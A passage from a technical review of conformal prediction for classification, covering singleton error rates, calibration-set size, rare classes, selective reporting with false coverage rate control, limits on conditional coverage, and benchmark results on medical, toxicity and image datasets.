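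Johansson and colleagues rejected between 10% and 90% of inputs, over 100 random splits of each dataset. On the german and transfusion datasets, the conformal estimates almost matched the true accuracy at every rejection level, while the classifiers' own probabilities overstated it. They also tried calibrating only on inputs that the classifier labelled positive. The estimate then gives the precision, the share of positive predictions that are right.

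Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that the earlier papers used different formulas and that none allowed for a fixed calibration set. They prove that the identity is exact in the online setting, where each true label is added to the data before the next prediction, if the method breaks ties at random. Each prediction then misses with probability exactly α, independently of the others.

A clinic that calibrates once has no such assurance. Its calibration set may happen to give 12% miscoverage instead of 10%. With 600 singletons and no empty sets per 1,000 patients, 20% of the singletons would then be wrong, although the formula gives 16.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues therefore build the sets at a lower level,

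α̃ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the acceptable probability of drawing a bad calibration set. With probability at least 1−δ, miscoverage is then no more than the original α. For 500 calibration examples, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the lower level is 0.052.

Their bound on the singleton error rate is too optimistic because it also puts α̃ in the numerator, while the result they cite limits miscoverage only to α. If 70% of the sets are singletons and none are empty, the cited result supports a bound of 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%, with α = 0.10. Their formula would give 0.052/0.70, or 7.4%, with α̃ = 0.052.

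With class-wise calibration, the identity holds within each class, but counting the empty sets among malignant cases requires knowing which cases are malignant. Linusson and colleagues assumed there were no empty sets, which makes the estimate cautious. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest using the frequencies seen in the training data. Groups defined by known features, such as age or sex, don't have this problem.

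### Error-reject curves

Each α gives a reject rate, the share of inputs that do not get a single label, and an error rate among those that do. Plotting one against the other for every α gives an error-reject curve. The reject rate is near 100% at both ends of the curve, because nearly every set has both labels when α is very small and nearly every set is empty when α is very large. It is lowest somewhere in between.

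Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues plotted these curves for three datasets:

- **Chemicals.** Since at most about 40% of the chemicals got a single label, the reject rate never falls below about 60%. Some reject rates occur at two values of α with different error rates. The smaller α is then the better choice because its error rate is lower.
- **Spam.** They trained a random forest on 500 emails, calibrated it on 500 and tested it on 100, and repeated this 1,000 times. The error rate could be made very low, but perhaps only by rejecting more emails than a user would accept.
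- **Californian housing.** They made predictions in ten batches and added the true labels to the data after each one. The training set started with 200 examples and grew by 100 per batch, while the calibration set stayed at 300.

The error rates for singletons were calculated as (mα − e)/s, where m is the number of inputs, e the number of empty sets and s the number of singletons. These estimates became noisy at large α, where there were many empty sets and few singletons. They can also be negative. With 12 empty sets among 100 inputs at α = 0.10, the numerator, which estimates the number of wrong singletons, would be −2.

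With the probability score and one shared threshold, the curve retraces the same line as α changes, apart from chance variation. Both empty and two-label sets go to the inputs closest to 50/50, so the same inputs keep a single label at a given reject rate. In the earlier 70/30 population, with ties broken at random, half of the uncertain inputs get both labels at α = 0.06, and half get none at α = 0.21. In both cases, 85% of inputs get one label and 7.1% of those labels are wrong. Coverage is 94% in the first case and 79% in the second, but someone who acts only on single-label sets would see no difference.

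*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives the general rule for two classes. Replacing thresholds t₁ and t₂ with 1−t₂ and 1−t₁ swaps the empty sets and the two-label sets and leaves every singleton unchanged.

### What the true labels are behind each type of set

Zwart proposes judging a calibrated rule by a table of set type against true label. With two classes, the table has eight cells, because there are four types of set (either label alone, both, or neither) and two true labels. Each cell holds the share of inputs with that combination. Coverage is the sum of the four cells in which the set contains the true label, so many different tables have the same coverage.

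Class-wise calibration controls the total number of misses in each class, but not how many of them are empty sets or wrong singletons, or how many of the correct sets have only one label. These numbers depend on how the classifier's scores are distributed.

Zwart's results on Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests for toxic effects, show how much this matters. For each of twelve tests, a classifier predicted whether a compound would be active or inactive, with a target of 90% coverage in each class. Zwart gives detailed results for two of them: SR-MMP, a test of cellular stress, and NR-AR, a test of a nuclear receptor. There were no empty sets in either, to the precision reported. Per 1,000 compounds, the results were:

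| Test and true label | One label, right | One label, wrong | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-MMP, inactive | 581 | 70 | 201 |
| SR-MMP, active | 106 | 11 | 31 |
| NR-AR, inactive | 73 | 60 | 818 |
| NR-AR, active | 28 | 1 | 20 |

Coverage was above 90% in both classes on both tests, but 77% of compounds got a single label on SR-MMP and only 16% on NR-AR. Of these single labels, 10.5% were wrong on SR-MMP and 38% on NR-AR.

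Zwart describes the wrong singletons on SR-MMP as few relative to all singletons, which is true overall but not for each label. Of the 592 compounds labelled only "inactive", 2% were really active. Of the 176 labelled only "active", 40% were really inactive. On NR-AR, 68% of the "active" labels were wrong. Inactive compounds are so much more common that mislabelling even a small share of them can produce as many false "active" labels as correct ones, or more. For active compounds, class-wise coverage is how often the set includes the label "active", but a chemist looking at the set needs to know how often a compound labelled "active" really is active.

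Each class's threshold also affects the other class's singletons. When two-label sets are possible, raising the threshold for "active" adds that label to more sets. This turns some {inactive} sets into two-label sets but leaves the {active} sets unchanged. A user who wants fewer false {active} sets must therefore raise the threshold for "inactive".

The table can also show whether acting on singletons makes sense. Suppose that on SR-MMP a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed active compound a loss of 10, and a retest a loss of 0.3. An "active" singleton is wrong 40% of the time, so accepting it has an expected loss of 0.40, and retesting is better. If the loss from a retest is 0.5, accepting the label is better. The set and its coverage are not enough to make this choice.

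### Correcting for a small calibration set, and auditing the result

Rare classes often have few calibration examples. NR-AR had about 77 active compounds for calibration, and some other tests had fewer. Zwart corrects for this with a small-sample method that is more exact than the α̃ formula. The user chooses α and δ, the acceptable probability that coverage falls short. Realised coverage follows a known Beta distribution, so the user can calculate the lowest threshold rank that keeps this probability within δ.

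With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.10, the usual threshold is the 91st score. Average coverage is just over 90%, but 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. For δ = 0.10, the correction uses the 95th score instead, which corresponds to a level of 0.059. Zwart simulated a million calibration sets, each followed by 100 new inputs. Coverage on the new inputs was below 90% in 41% of cases with the usual threshold and in 9.6% with the corrected one. The α̃ formula would give a negative level here, so it could not be used.

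Even the exact correction requires at least 22 calibration examples per class when α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, so the clinic with 19 patients could not use it.

Making coverage more dependable leaves fewer single-label sets. Over all twelve toxicity tests and 100 random splits, the correction reduced the share of cases where coverage fell short from 31% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of single-label sets from 52% to 40%. A correction based on a worst-case inequality reduced the shortfalls to 0.5% of cases, but only 22% of its sets had a single label.

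The correction applies only to coverage. To measure the other rates, Zwart fixes the thresholds and then fills in the table from a separate audit set of labelled examples. The calibration set cannot be used because it determined the threshold. If the threshold is the 95th of 100 scores, exactly 95 calibration examples are covered, regardless of the coverage on new inputs. In the audit set, each count follows a binomial distribution, so standard methods give an exact confidence interval. This holds for one rule and for rates chosen in advance, but not for a rule selected from many because it did best in the audit.

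When there is too little data for an audit set, Zwart leaves out each calibration example in turn, recalculates the thresholds, and tests the rule on the omitted example. On SR-MMP, this estimated that inactive compounds with a single label made up 66.2% of all compounds, compared with 65.1% in the audit. The method worked well there but has no guarantee, and Zwart recommends it only for planning.

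Only 53 of the 319 fat-soluble molecules in the solubility study counted as soluble in water. Zwart varied α and δ for each class and compared the results per 1,000 molecules. One setting, chosen to avoid discarding soluble molecules, gave both labels to 785 and a single label to 215. It wrongly excluded only 3 soluble molecules, but of the 77 it labelled only "soluble", about 70 were insoluble. These estimates are rough, and the range for the 70 is 27 to 130.

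Another setting gave both labels to only 514 molecules. Its published counts add up to only 909 molecules, so its singleton error rate is unclear. It also used a higher α for both classes, so the comparison shows a tradeoff between coverage and single labels rather than a difference between two rules with equal coverage.

### Reporting only the informative sets

People often ignore sets that list every label, but the remaining sets do not have the same coverage as the full collection. In the example with 400 two-label sets, all 100 misses are among the other 600, so someone who reports only those 600 has an error rate of 16.7% instead of 10%.

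Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, aim to limit the false coverage rate. This is the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label, counted as zero when there are no reports. The user first defines which sets are informative, for example those that leave out at least one label. Their method, InfoSP, then works on a batch of m new inputs:

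1. Build every set at level α and count the informative ones. Call this number s.
2. Rebuild these sets at the lower level αs/m. Some will grow and stop being informative, so count again.
3. Repeat with the new count until it stops changing. Report the sets that are still informative, built at the final level.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets are singletons at α = 0.10, so the next level is 0.06. If 500 are still singletons at 0.06, the level becomes 0.05, and if all 500 remain singletons, the procedure stops. At this level, about 50 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. The two-label sets cannot miss, so all 50 misses are among the 500 reported sets, an error rate of 10%.

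The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, gives the same result. For each input, it uses the lowest level at which the set is informative, which with two classes is the smaller p-value. Gazin and colleagues prove that the false coverage rate is still at most α. The full proof is harder than the arithmetic above because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set and the selection depends on those p-values.

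They also add the classifier's top label to any set they would otherwise report as empty. If a two-class classifier's error rate is already below α, InfoSP can report the classifier's top label for almost every input.

One experiment used small photographs of birds, cats and dogs, with 5,000 calibration images, 1,000 test images and α = 0.10. Reporting only the ordinary conformal sets that left out at least one animal gave a false coverage rate of roughly 15%, about 50% above the target. InfoSP kept the rate close to 10%. It reported fewer sets, but their average size was about the same.

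The user can also count a set as informative only if it excludes a particular class. On the toxicity tests, a chemist could report only sets that exclude "inactive". The false coverage rate would then apply to the compounds flagged as active. The method could limit wrong flags to 10% of these compounds on average, although it might flag far fewer compounds.

InfoSP is often too cautious for this purpose because it lowers the level to allow for misses on all inputs, including those it will not report. Gazin and colleagues offer a second method, InfoSCOP, which uses part of the calibration data to screen out inputs unlikely to get an informative set. It screens the remaining calibration examples in the same way, to keep them comparable with the new inputs, and then runs InfoSP on what is left. In their simulations, this gave more correct and precise reports when the aim was to exclude a class,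 but it did not help when any set smaller than the full label set counted as informative.

Both methods start from ordinary conformal sets and change the level. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, choose the set and decide whether to report it in a single step. For each input, they give every informative set C the value

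w(C) × P(C) + μ × (P(C) − (1−α)),

where P(C) is the classifier's probability that C contains the true label, w(C) is a weight that favours small sets, and μ is a penalty shared by all inputs. They take the set with the highest value and report it if the value is positive.

One of their examples has three labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weight is one divided by the number of labels, and α = 0.10. The top label alone has a value of 0.5 − 0.4μ, and the top two labels together have 0.4 − 0.1μ. The method therefore reports one label if μ is below 1/3, two if μ is between 1/3 and 4, and nothing if μ is 4 or more.

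The classifier's probabilities may be wrong, so μ has to come from the calibration data. The method, called OGInfoSP, raises μ from zero until this estimate of the error rate is at most α:

[(1 + calibration sets that would be reported and miss) / (n+1)] ÷ [new sets reported / m].

Solomon and colleagues prove that the false coverage rate is then at most α for any sample size, if the inputs are independent draws from one population and raising μ never removes a label from an input's chosen set.

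If only singletons count as informative, the method reduces to reporting the top label when its probability is above a cut-off and abstaining otherwise. Suppose there are 500 calibration examples and 500 new inputs. With a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier mislabels 39 of the calibration examples above the cut-off, and 410 of the new inputs are above it. The estimated error rate among answered inputs is (40/501) ÷ (410/500), or 9.7%, which is acceptable at α = 0.10. The method needs only the classifier's top probability and a calibration set, so there is no need to construct a conformal set. Zhao and Su had published the same rule in 2023.

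In simulations with ten overlapping classes and α = 0.05, the new method's false coverage rate was close to 5% over a wide range of conditions. The rates for InfoSP and InfoSCOP tended to fall below 5%, and both methods produced fewer correct reports, especially when the aim was to exclude a class. The new method also did much better than both on photographs in ten classes. There, the error rate from reporting ordinary conformal sets without correction happened to stay below the 10% target, so selection does not always raise the error rate. Reporting the classifier's top label whenever it counted as informative gave an error rate far above 10%.

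These guarantees apply to a batch of inputs, but a clinic sees its patients one at a time. Solomon and colleagues have a version for this that chooses μ from the calibration data alone. Its finite-sample guarantee is weaker. For each new input, the probability that the method reports a set *and* the set is wrong is at most α. A method that reports sets for one patient in five and is wrong on half of those would meet this condition at α = 0.10. In their simulations, the error rate among reported sets was nearly the same as in the batch version. They also prove that, under further assumptions, this error rate is at most the target in the limit as the training and calibration sets grow.

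## Theory: why sets can grow until they exclude nothing

A prediction set may include every label because the input is hard to classify, the calibration set is too small to exclude any label, a class is rare, or the method must guarantee more than coverage on average. More calibration data can shrink the sets when examples are scarce, but it does not help with classes that truly overlap.

### Too few calibration examples

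If the threshold's rank, (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, is greater than n, no calibration score has that rank. The procedure then sets the threshold to infinity, and every label enters every set, whatever the classifier predicts. To get a finite threshold, the user needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A prediction set can include every label because no conformal p-value can be below 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 19 calibration patients, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so no label can be excluded at α = 0.04. Even if the classifier assigns a 99.99% probability to a patient's mass being benign, the set contains both "benign" and "malignant".

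| α | Smallest n with a finite threshold | Values of n for which the threshold is the worst calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 9 to 18 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 19 to 38 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 49 to 98 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 99 to 198 |

When the calibration set is just above the minimum size, one unusual or mislabelled example can therefore determine the prediction set for every input. Take a two-class classifier that is wrong on 5% of inputs, with the probability score and α = 0.10. With plenty of calibration data, no input would get two labels, because α is above the error rate. But the chance that at least one calibration example is misclassified is 37% with 9 examples and 60% with 18. A single error puts the worst score above 1/2, and inputs close to 50/50 then get both labels.

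Small calibration sets can also lead to coverage well below the target. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calculate that with ten examples at α = 0.10, about 11% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%.

### Rare classes under class-wise calibration

With class-wise calibration, the minimum number of calibration cases applies to each class separately. Suppose the clinic has hundreds of benign calibration cases but only eight malignant ones. At α = 0.10, the malignant threshold is infinite, so every set includes "malignant". A patient can get {malignant} or both labels, but the clinic can't rule out cancer for anyone.

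If 1% of patients have a malignant mass, 900 calibration patients include nine malignant cases on average, and often fewer. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, suggests that a typical category should have at least about 100 examples, which would take 10,000 patients.

A stricter miscoverage level makes the shortage of calibration examples worse. In the face-photograph study, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova wanted the sets for all 14 photo requirements to be correct at once, but with α = 0.10 for each requirement, this happened for only 27% of photographs. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of requirements. At the resulting level of about 0.007, a finite threshold requires at least 139 calibration examples of each violation. Even the most common violation had only 93 to 143, depending on how they split the data. The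 violation label therefore entered nearly every set, and every photograph had to be retaken. A shared threshold for both classes stayed finite because it used about 820 photographs, but 96% of photographs still needed a retake.

The problem is greatest when there are hundreds of classes, which is also when it is most tempting to calibrate each class separately, because a shared threshold can cover some classes much more often than others. When Ding and colleagues used a shared threshold on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

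Their 2023 solution, clustered calibration, pools classes with similar scores:

1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles. Put classes with too few examples into a separate "null" cluster.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold for each cluster. For the null cluster, use the threshold from all classes together.

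Coverage is then at least 1−α within each regular cluster, but not necessarily within each class. The same guarantee would hold for each class if all classes in a cluster had the same score distribution. On four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, Ding and colleagues found that clustering usually gave a better combination of class coverage and set size than either a shared threshold or a separate threshold for each class. The rarest classes gain little because the null cluster gives them the shared threshold, which may have been the cause of their poor coverage.

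Many real collections consist mostly of rare classes. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied Pl@ntNet-300K, a set of plant photographs covering 1,081 species. Their results at α = 0.10 were:

| Method | Average labels per set | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| Class-wise thresholds | 780 | 0 |
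| Shared threshold, prevalence-adjusted score | 2.57 | 180 |

The prevalence-adjusted score divides the classifier's probability for a species by that species' share of the training images. A species with a probability of 2% and a 0.01% share of the images has a ratio of 200, while one with a probability of 30% and a 5% share has a ratio of 6, so the rarer species enters the set first. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon prove that, if the true probabilities are known, this ordering gives the highest coverage, averaged equally across species, for a given set size. Ordinary calibration sets the threshold, so overall coverage of at least 1−α is still guaranteed, but coverage for each individual species is not.

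Their other method replaces infinite thresholds with 1, the highest possible score, then takes a weighted average of each species' own threshold and the shared one. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, the sets average 7.6 labels instead of 780. On iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 species, the average falls from 7,430 to 55.8.

This small change in weight has a large effect because the classifier gives most rare species probabilities close to zero. Suppose the shared threshold is 0.90, which admits labels with a probability of at least 10%. A species whose own threshold is 1 enters every set, but with 99% of the weight on its own threshold and 1% on the shared one, its threshold becomes 0.999. It then needs a probability of at least 0.1%, so most sets exclude it.

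The averaged threshold is never below both of the original ones, so whenever the new set misses the true label, at least one of the original sets would have missed it too. Each original set misses the label with probability at most α, so the new set's overall coverage is at least 1−2α. In the experiments, its coverage was close to 1−α.

### Classes with no calibration data

Some classes have no calibration examples. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, simulated this on ImageNet by deleting every calibration example of 300 classes. Class-wise calibration gives these classes an infinite threshold, so every set would contain at least 300 labels.

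They instead predict how far a class's threshold should be from the shared one, using the number of examples in the class and the weights in the classifier's last layer, which show how close the class is to competing classes. They fit this predictor on classes that have calibration data, apply only a fraction of the predicted correction, usually about a tenth, and then recalibrate all thresholds together. Applying the full correction lowered coverage of the worst-covered class by 58 percentage points.

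For one class of audio equipment, the method lowered the probability the label needed to enter a set from 3.4% to 1.9%, and the class's coverage rose from 66% to 75%. Among the 300 classes, it raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size. A correction based on the test labels would have raised that coverage by 14 points.

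This is weaker evidence for truly rare classes, because the classifier had trained on plenty of examples of the 300 classes and its weights for them were well estimated. When Octadion and colleagues disturbed these weights by as much as the weights of rare plant species differ from those of other species, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points. The method gave no improvement on iNaturalist. On Pl@ntNet they found a gain of 1.9 points, but only after restricting the test to the 98 species with at least 75 test examples.

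They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even the correction based on the test labels showed no improvement. The median species had three held-out examples on Pl@ntNet and two on iNaturalist. A user with so little data cannot calibrate a rare class or check whether a substitute method works.

### Overlap that no classifier can remove

Even with unlimited calibration data and perfectly accurate probabilities, some problems require large sets. With two classes, choosing the more probable label gives the lowest possible error rate, ε. If ε is above the miscoverage level α, predicting one label per input is wrong too often, so some inputs must get both labels.

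Giving an input both labels removes its chance of error, which is the probability of its less likely label and therefore at most 1/2. To bring misses down from ε to α, the share of two-label sets must be at least

2(ε − α).

Empty sets can't lower this minimum because they only add misses. The bound is exact when the two labels are equally likely for every input that gets both. If the classifier has no information and the classes are equally common, ε is 50%, and at least 80% of inputs must get both labels at α = 0.10. In the pure-noise example, 81% did, which is close to the minimum.

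If the doubtful inputs are further from 50/50, each two-label set removes fewer misses, so more are needed. In the 70/30 population, ε is 12%, and each uncertain input has a 40% chance of error. At α = 0.05, the share of inputs that must get both labels is therefore at least

(0.12 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 17.5%.

The probability score reaches this minimum if it breaks ties at random. The cumulative score gives both labels to 26.25% of inputs, which offsets the coverage it loses by giving empty sets to some inputs whose label is certain.

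The minimum grows quickly when the classes overlap gradually. Suppose a blood test has normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 in benign cases and +1 in malignant ones, and that both are equally common. The best possible error rate is 15.9%. The smallest shares of two-label sets are:

| α | Simple bound, 2(ε − α) | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12% | 14% |
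| 0.05 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 62% |

At α = 0.01, even patients with fairly clear results must get both labels, because ruling out the less likely diagnosis would miss the true one too often.

The same argument applies to more classes. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's theorem gives the smallest average set size possible with any score at a given coverage level. If ten classes are equally common and indistinguishable, sets with 90% coverage must contain nine labels on average.

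The minimum depends on what the classifier can observe. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova classified the same photographs using three groups of features. The share of class-wise sets that contained both labels was 4% with all 21 features, 10% with the result of the relevant photo check and seven general measurements, and 55% with the seven measurements alone. Coverage of violations was at least 90% each time. Some of the advantage of using all 21 features was an artifact of the data, because each photograph broke only one rule, so a failed check on one requirement suggested that the others were met.

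Someone who sees many two-label sets can't tell from the sets alone whether the classes overlap or the classifier is poor. A better classifier or an additional measurement may shrink the sets, but more calibration data won't, except by making the threshold more stable.

### How small probabilities fill a set

With many classes, the cumulative score can make sets much larger than the overlap requires. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top label a probability of 90% and each of the other 999 about 0.01%. If the threshold is 95%, the set needs about 500 more labels to cover the remaining five percentage points. A probability cut-off of 2% would include only the top label.

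According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the threshold can be so high because the classifier's estimates for very unlikely labels are mostly noise, which makes the order of these labels close to random. When the true label is among them, its cumulative score is close to 1. If this happens for 5% of the calibration set, the threshold for a 95% target is also close to 1. The prediction set for every new input must then include many labels to reach the threshold, even when the top label is almost certainly right.

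Their method, RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets), adds a penalty for low-ranked labels. The score of a label at rank r is

(probabilities of the labels ranked above it) + u × (its own probability) + λ × max(0, r − k),

where u is the random fraction, k is the number of ranks without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each further rank. With k = 5 and λ = 0.01, the label at rank 10 in the example has a penalty of 0.05. Its score is at least 0.951, just above the threshold, so the set contains about nine labels instead of 500.

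In practice the threshold would change too, because RAPS calibrates the penalised scores. This preserves the coverage guarantee but limits the penalty's effect. If more than a share α of true labels are far down the list, the threshold has to rise until the sets reach them. When few are, the penalty makes the sets much smaller. On ImageNet at α = 0.10, the average set shrank from 19 labels to 2 with one of the classifiers. Two-class problems have no long tail of unlikely labels, so this cause of large sets does not arise there.

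### Requiring coverage at every input

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves that when inputs are continuous and nothing is known about their distribution, no method for numerical prediction can guarantee coverage at every input unless its prediction intervals are infinitely long.

Vovk proves the version for classification. If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at almost every input, for every possible distribution, then each label must enter the set with probability at least 1−α, even labels that are obviously wrong. The argument is by contradiction:

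- Suppose that for patients in some region, the method includes "malignant" with a probability below 90%, although it guarantees 90% coverage at every input.
- Because the inputs are continuous, the region can be made so small that a sample of n patients almost never includes anyone from it.
- Now imagine a second population that is the same everywhere else, but in which every patient in this region has a malignant mass.
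- Samples from the two populations look the same nearly every time, so the method still includes "malignant" in the region with a probability below 90%.
- In the second population, however, "malignant" is always the correct label there. Coverage is below 90%, which breaks the guarantee.

The same holds for "benign". Each label must therefore be in the set at least 90% of the time, so both must be in it together at least 80% of the time. A classifier with no information would need the same share of two-label sets. With K classes, sets must contain at least (1−α)K labels on average.

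Vovk points out that the useless method described earlier, which returns all labels with probability 1−α and none otherwise, has exactly the right coverage for every patient. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman therefore slightly overstate the consequence when they describe it as every set containing every label.

The result does not apply to inputs that can recur exactly. If the input is a questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions, a clinic can calibrate each of the 1,024 possible answer sheets separately. At α = 0.10, it would need at least nine patients for each one.

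Requiring a particular coverage rate for each individual input is questionable when the inputs are photographs. Ding and colleagues note that a picture of a dog is always a picture of a dog, so the label is not random once the picture is fixed. A fixed prediction rule therefore either always includes the correct label in its set for that picture or never does. Ding and colleagues consider coverage within each class a more natural goal.

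### Which weaker guarantees remain possible

One might settle for coverage in every large enough group of patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider such a guarantee in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, requiring 1−α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, no matter how the group is defined.

An easy way to achieve this is to use the level αδ instead of α. If only a share αδ of all patients have sets that miss, the miss rate in a group of size δ is at most α, even if every miss falls in that group. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the level is 0.005. That level requires at least 199 calibration examples, and in the 70/30 population it raises the minimum share of two-label sets from 17.5% to 28.75%.

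Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions with continuous inputs, this simple solution is essentially the best any method can do. This is because the guarantee covers every group, including one made up of exactly the patients whose sets are wrong.

Useful guarantees are possible if the user restricts the groups in advance. For groups that do not overlap, such as age bands, a separate threshold for each is enough. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every large enough group and give each input the highest threshold of any group it belongs to.

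This works well if the collection of groups is simple, as when each group is all patients within some distance of a given patient and there are only a few input variables. With many variables, distance can define so many groups that the problem returns. Under a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, the impossibility result applies to distance-based groups when there are n examples and at least 2n+1 variables, as with fewer than 500 examples of 1,000-pixel images.

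*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other achievable goals, including coverage within each class and coverage that holds for most calibration sets. Another is to choose a function of the input, such as age, and require that deviations from the target coverage average to zero when weighted by that function. If the function is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, this means correct coverage for patients over 65.

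Lei and Wasserman instead divide the inputs into small regions, guarantee coverage within each, and make the regions smaller as data accumulate. If the distribution is smooth enough, coverage at each individual input approaches the target. With a limited calibration set, however, smaller regions again contain too few examples. Dividing 500 patients equally among 50 regions leaves ten in each, and at α = 0.10 the threshold in every region is again its worst score.

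## Benchmark experiments: how often sets are empty, single or large

### Breast cancer at 98% coverage

Four misclassified patients probably explain most of the breast cancer experiment's results. The data describe 569 breast masses by 30 measurements of their cell nuclei. Gauthier and colleagues trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on 70% of the cases. It misclassified four of the other 171, an accuracy of 97.7%. In each of 200 runs, they drew half of the 171 cases at random for calibration and picked one of the rest as the test patient. At α = 0.02, 166 runs gave a single label, 33 gave both labels and one gave an empty set.

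Gauthier and colleagues don't explain these counts, but their design may explain them. With 85 calibration cases, the rank of the threshold is 86 × 0.98 = 84.28, rounded up to 85, so the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set. If that set includes any of the four misclassified patients, the worst of their scores is the threshold, and two-label sets are possible but empty ones are not. If it includes none of them, empty sets are possible but two-label sets are not.

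The chance of missing all four is about 6%, or 12 runs in 200. Two-label sets were therefore possible in about 188 runs and occurred in 33, while empty sets were possible in about 12 and occurred in one.

Far more sets contained two labels than coverage required. A threshold at the worst of 85 scores gives average coverage of 85/86, or 98.8%. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, coverage could rise from 97.7% to 98.8% with as few as a little over 2% of patients getting both labels, but 16.5% of the runs gave both. The 2% figure assumes that every patient with two labels is at 50/50. Here, the threshold depends on the classifier's most confident mistake. Suppose the classifier gave that patient's true diagnosis a probability of only 3%. Every patient whose less likely diagnosis has a probability of at least 3% then gets both labels. The worst of the four errors falls into the calibration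 set about half of the time, so a single patient sets the threshold in about 100 of the 200 runs.

All 200 runs used the same trained classifier and the same 171 cases. A different split, on which the classifier made two errors or seven, could have given quite different counts.

Gauthier and colleagues also ran the standard method at a higher fixed α, the average of the levels their own method had selected to return at most one label. This gave 196 single-label sets, four two-label sets and no empty ones. The average must have been below 5/86, or 5.8%, because two-label sets are impossible above that level even when all four errors are in the calibration set.

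A fixed miscoverage level can still leave some patients with an uninformative set. A doctor who wants one label for every patient could instead use the classifier's own prediction, which was right 97.7% of the time, almost reaching the experiment's 98% target.

### The same patients at 80% coverage

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, had used the same 569 cases with a coverage target of 80%, so the miscoverage level was ten times as high. They applied full conformal prediction, which has no separate calibration set, to a Bayesian logistic regression. Refitting the model for every candidate label would have been slow, so they drew 8,000 plausible sets of model parameters once and reweighted them for each candidate. They repeated this on 50 random splits and did the same with 195 voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease.

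| Experiment | α | No label | One label | Both labels | Single labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, breast cancer | 0.02 | 0.5% | 83% | 16.5% | not reported |
| Fong and Holmes, breast cancer | 0.20 | 18.6% | 81.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Fong and Holmes, Parkinson's | 0.20 | 7.0% | 92.7% | 0.3% | 12.4% |

The two seemingly opposite breast cancer results both fit the rule that empty sets replace two-label sets once α exceeds the classifier's error rate. Fong and Holmes do not report that error rate, but it can be estimated from their ordinary Bayesian sets, which include the fewest labels whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. With these sets, about 1% of all patients got a wrong single label and 5.9% got both labels. Even if the more probable label was wrong for half of those 5.9%, the error rate would be about 4%, far below an α of 0.20.

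The rule was derived for split conformal prediction, which Fong and Holmes also tested. Their split conformal sets contained the true label 81.4% of the time and had an average of 0.82 labels per patient, so at least 18% of the sets were empty.

Out of 1,000 patients, 186 got an empty set, although the model had probably misclassified no more than about 40. Around 150 patients therefore lost a correct diagnosis because the user had asked for only 80% coverage. The ordinary Bayesian sets covered 99% of patients and were never empty, but they have no coverage guarantee.

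In the Parkinson's data, α was much closer to the error rate. About 11.5% of all recordings got a wrong single label, and another 7% got no label. If the model was wrong on half of the recordings with no label, its error rate was about 15%. Coverage had to fall by only about five percentage points to reach the target, so there were fewer empty sets. The split version, which trained its classifier on only half as many recordings, averaged 1.05 labels per set, so at least 5% of its sets contained both labels.

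Fong and Holmes also looked at the predicted probabilities behind the empty sets. In the Parkinson's data, most were close to 0.5. In the breast cancer data, they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some patients got no label even though the model gave one diagnosis a fairly high probability. They suggest that giving the user the predicted probability may be more informative when a set is empty.

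### Accuracy and set size with more classes

With more classes, the average number of labels in a set also depends on how the classifier's error rate compares with α. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They used half of each dataset for calibration and set α to 0.10. The table shows four models on two datasets. ScienceQA contains school science questions, and MMMU-Pro contains harder, professional-level questions with up to ten options.

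| Model | ScienceQA: accuracy | Labels, probability score | Labels, cumulative score | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | Labels, probability score | Labels, cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 90.4% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Molmo 7B D | 87.3% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 14.8% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 65.9% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 16.6% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
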